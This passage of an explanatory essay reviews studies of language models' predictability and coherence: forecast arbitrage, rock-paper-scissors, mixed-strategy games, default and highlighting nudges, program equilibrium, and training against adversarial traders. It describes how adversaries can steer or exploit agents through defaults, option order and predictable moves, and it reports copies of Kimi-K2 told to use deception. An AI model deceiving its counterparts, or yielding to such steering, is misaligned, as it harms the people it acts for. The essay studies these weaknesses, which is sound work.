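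The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions, so its forecasts were highly predictable but still incoherent, and most of that incoherence didn't come from randomness. The profit almost disappeared when the researchers asked it about all 14 events in one prompt instead of separately, though this gives no reason to think its answers became harder to predict. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent raised the profit.

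### Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the odds

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama-3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. Before each round, the opponent saw the model's probability for each possible move, but not the move it actually chose, and played the best reply to the most likely one. A *base* model has learned only to continue text, while an *Instruct* model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The net score is wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

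| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: wins | Losses | Net | Hide-and-seek: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, in theory | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | +71.4 |
| 8-billion-weight base | 26.3 | 47.9 | −21.6 | +33.8 |
| 8-billion-weight Instruct | 20.9 | 57.8 | −36.9 | −13.0 |
| 70-billion-weight base | 34.4 | 49.4 | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| 70-billion-weight Instruct | 17.0 | 67.1 | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In $1 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the larger Instruct model would lose an average of 50 cents a round, whereas it would lose nothing on average by choosing each move with equal probability. Three other kinds of further training also made the models easier to beat. The trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, much like the students in the fox-and-rabbit game.

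The larger base model lost less than the smaller one, but the larger Instruct model lost more. So the Instruct models' further training, rather than size alone, makes them predictable, perhaps because it rewards them for settling on one good answer.

### Reasoning and random numbers

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might be expected to help. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with an uneven version of matching pennies. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version of the game, the payoffs were as follows, with the model's first:

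| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium the model plays Top half the time, because the opponent is indifferent between Left and Right only at that frequency. The $80 prize doesn't change this, since it doesn't affect the opponent's payoffs. But when the large prize was eight times the base prize, all six models chose Top in at least 95 percent of replies after reasoning. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of human players chose Top.

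An opponent who knows that a model plays Top 97 percent of the time will play Right. He averages $19.70 instead of the $15 he gets in equilibrium, and the model averages only $10.30. As with the patrols, the model would gain if it could commit to the right odds and publish them. If the opponent knew it would play Top 49 percent of the time, he would do slightly better with Left, and the model would average $44.30. But Foster's prompt described a single round against someone with the same information as the model, so the models had no reason to think the opponent knew their odds.

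Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply, Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium odds and then gave a reason for choosing one move, as did Haiku in the opponent's role. The two moves have equal expected payoffs in equilibrium, so giving a reason for choosing one isn't necessarily incoherent, but copies of a model tend to choose the same one. When the large prize was twice the base prize, so that the two moves were equally attractive, each model in the role shown above picked whichever move the prompt listed first in at least 96 percent of replies. Averaged over both listing orders, the choices look like fair coin flips, but an opponent who could see the prompt, or guess its order, would win almost every round.

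In another task, Foster told the models what odds to use. With reasoning, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier option every time the odds were unequal, even at two to one. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Showing the models their earlier choices helped five of the six get close to an even split when the prompt asked for one, but they did it by switching options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw the last move could usually predict the next.

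A tool that supplied random numbers largely solved this problem, cutting every model's average error to 3 points or less, about what chance alone would produce. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* had similarly reported in 2024 that a model could write code to randomize its moves but couldn't randomize them itself.

The tool was less effective in the game, because the models could choose whether to use it. Haiku used it nearly every time and Luna usually did. Foster found no reliable profit for an opponent who had learned these two models' habits, but against the other four, such an opponent could still earn 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium. Gemma used the tool in only 7 percent of decisions when one prize was much larger than the rest. Foster therefore suggests that if a company knows the right odds, it should specify them and supply the tool rather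 than leave both decisions to the model.

Foster calculated these profits by using half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's move and the other half to score it. So an opponent can learn a habit from some copies of a model and use it against other copies under similar prompts. The calculation doesn't show how quickly a real opponent would learn the habit, or whether the habit would persist under a particular company's private instructions.

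### Defaults and highlights

Adversaries can also profit from how they present options. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports on *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study by Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the study's game, fourteen models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families chose among baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to reveal a prize before choosing. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used the same kinds of nudge on eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

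When one basket was preselected as the default, people accepted it about 88 percent of the time and several models 99 to 100 percent. When the game highlighted unhelpful information by making it cheaper to reveal, people used it 57 percent of the time and most models 83 to 100 percent. Some models were less likely than people to accept a late suggestion, doing so 7 to 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people.

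Accepting a default can be sensible for a player who knows nothing about the baskets, because it saves the effort of looking. But if a model has the same information each time and strictly prefers whichever basket is labeled the default, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains its choices. Whoever assigns the labels can then predict its next choice with certainty without knowing its other preferences, and a shop could use the same habit to sell its worst basket. Ignoring the labels would remove both the inconsistency and the labeler's ability to steer the model, so this experiment can't show which of the two an adversary would be punishing.

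Models that reasoned longer followed unhelpful nudges less often. The researchers estimated that the extra reasoning could make an agent 30 to 100 times as expensive to run. A company might reasonably accept some exploitation instead.

### Programs that read each other

A program can also benefit from being readable, as people did when they were known to refuse low offers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round with hidden choices, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

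In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz had each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. The simplest one that sustains cooperation works like this:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the original program defects, so the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by changing programs alone, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

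The programs can cooperate because each is completely transparent and predictable. Like the leader who plays Down half the time, each program makes a move that looks irrational by itself, since defecting against an opponent that cooperates would earn 5. Submitting this program is still coherent, because it earns 3 and any other earns at most 1. Unlike someone who fakes an angry stare, a mimic can't copy the program's text without also copying its behavior, provided the displayed code is the code that runs.

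The program is fragile, though, because two players who mean to cooperate will defect and get 1 each if their programs differ by one blank space. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove certain facts about the other program, even if the two programs' text doesn't match.

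Language models can read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, classified about 88 percent of them correctly, even with comments and informative names removed. Programs that randomized were harder to classify.

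They then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. After each game, the copies could read their opponent's program and write a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The copies told to use deception didn't substantially outperform their opponents. The honest copies lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

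Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest copies and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the copies that simply maximized their score took over.

These experiments don't test Tennenholtz's result directly, because over ten rounds a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The copies increasingly relied on this, and their programs analyzed the opponent's code much less after the first game. A one-shot version with some programs readable and others hidden would show more clearly what transparency contributes.

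### What training against an adversary changes

Training against adversaries could also change a model's weights. Researchers could test whether this makes the model more coherent or only harder to predict by training three sets of copies. The first set would play matching pennies against a program that predicts their moves, the second would face a trader who exploits inconsistent preferences and forecasts, and the third would train on the same material without an adversary. Researchers would then test all three sets on new material, measuring how much a new trader could earn and how often a new predictor guessed the next move.

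If pressure from adversaries produces coherence in general, the copies trained at matching pennies should also lose less to the new trader than the third set does. If they lose as much to the trader as the third set does, but the new predictor does worse against them, training has only made them harder to predict. The new predictor should be stronger than the one used in training. Otherwise, as with the rats that out-predicted a weak program, the copies may have learned a pattern that only their old opponent misses.

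Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ran an experiment similar to the trader's half of this design. Suppose a model gives a statement a 70 percent chance of being true and its negation 50 percent. A trader can sell the model a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens, making 20 cents, or 10 cents per dollar staked. Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to reduce such profits, including those from asking the same question in two formats.

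In the first experiment, the trader's typical profit on negations was 33 cents per dollar against models trained only on factual questions, and 0.3 cents against models trained against the trader. But the models in two of the four runs lost much of their ability to answer questions correctly. Dragonevskiy found that models could keep the trader from profiting by rating every statement 50 percent likely, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. A second experiment also penalized inaccurate probabilities. Profits on negations fell to about 0.15 cents per dollar, and accuracy on new factual questions was 85 percent, slightly better than without the trader.

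A further comparison removed the trader but kept the penalty for inaccuracy. Profits on negations fell by more than half compared with ordinary training, but profits from changing the format didn't fall. The trader therefore made the model more coherent in a way the accuracy penalty alone did not. The evidence comes from one author's preprint and mostly from small models. Some runs with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, became unstable.

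Dragonevskiy didn't measure whether training changed how well an opponent could predict the model's moves in a game. But a model that rates every statement 50 percent likely is completely predictable, and this trader still can't make money from it. Foster's random-number tool made models harder to predict without altering their weights. Neither experiment measured both coherence and predictability before and after training, so they can't show whether pressure to be coherent would also make a model harder to predict, or the reverse.
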